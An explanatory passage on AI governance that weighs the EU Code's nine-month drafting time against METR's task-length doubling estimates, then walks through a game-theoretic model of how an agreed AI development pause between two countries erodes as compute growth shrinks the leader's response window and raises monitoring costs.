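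The EU's Code took nine months to draft, and AI capabilities can change substantially in that time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR estimated the length of tasks that AI models could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in 2024. Over nine months, it would grow about 2.4 times at the seven-month rate, or almost fivefold if it doubled every four months.

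These figures measure ability on the tasks METR chose, mostly in software, so the danger may not have grown as quickly. But a clause written for the models available in the first month might not suit the models available by the ninth. Consultation can improve a rule and, as in the EU, reveal which objections matter. An interim rule would let a regulator keep some of that benefit without leaving developers unregulated during the consultation.

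### Why an agreed pause gets harder to keep

An agreement to pause AI development can weaken over time, even after everyone has stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of which is six months behind the other in AI. Both stop improving their models but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months, so the later the follower secretly resumes, the faster it can catch up. The time it needs to catch up is the leader's *response window*, within which the leader must notice and restart its own programme.

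In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race is worth 1. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time and 1 if the rival does. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%, and reaching that chance takes more monitoring when the window for discovery is shorter. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, and the required spending reaches that amount when the window falls to 6.89 months.

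| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Value of cooperating, after monitoring costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

Cooperation becomes worth less than racing after 18.9 months. If both countries also did the same safety research and could verify it, the agreement could last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8 months, while doubling that cost would prevent it from starting. A country that needed two months to restart its programme could rely on the agreement for only 10.9 months. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement couldn't begin at the original monitoring cost.

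Gan chose the values and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. In the model, even a temporary lead is also decisive. In the main scenario, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still be first to reach AI that outperforms top human experts in every field, so the cheating wouldn't be decisive if only that final result mattered. At the point where cheating stops being worthwhile, a country that cheated would still have a 68% chance of avoiding detection.

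The general mechanism is more convincing than the dates, and it would probably apply to a coalition of companies that kept buying chips during a pause. An inspection that finds cheating within ten months would be fast enough at the start of Gan's pause but too slow a year later, when the window has shrunk to 8.61 months. If the members spent the first six months of a pause arguing about inspections, the monitoring they needed would rise by about 17%. They would do better to agree on the budget, and on faster inspections for each later stage, before the pause begins.
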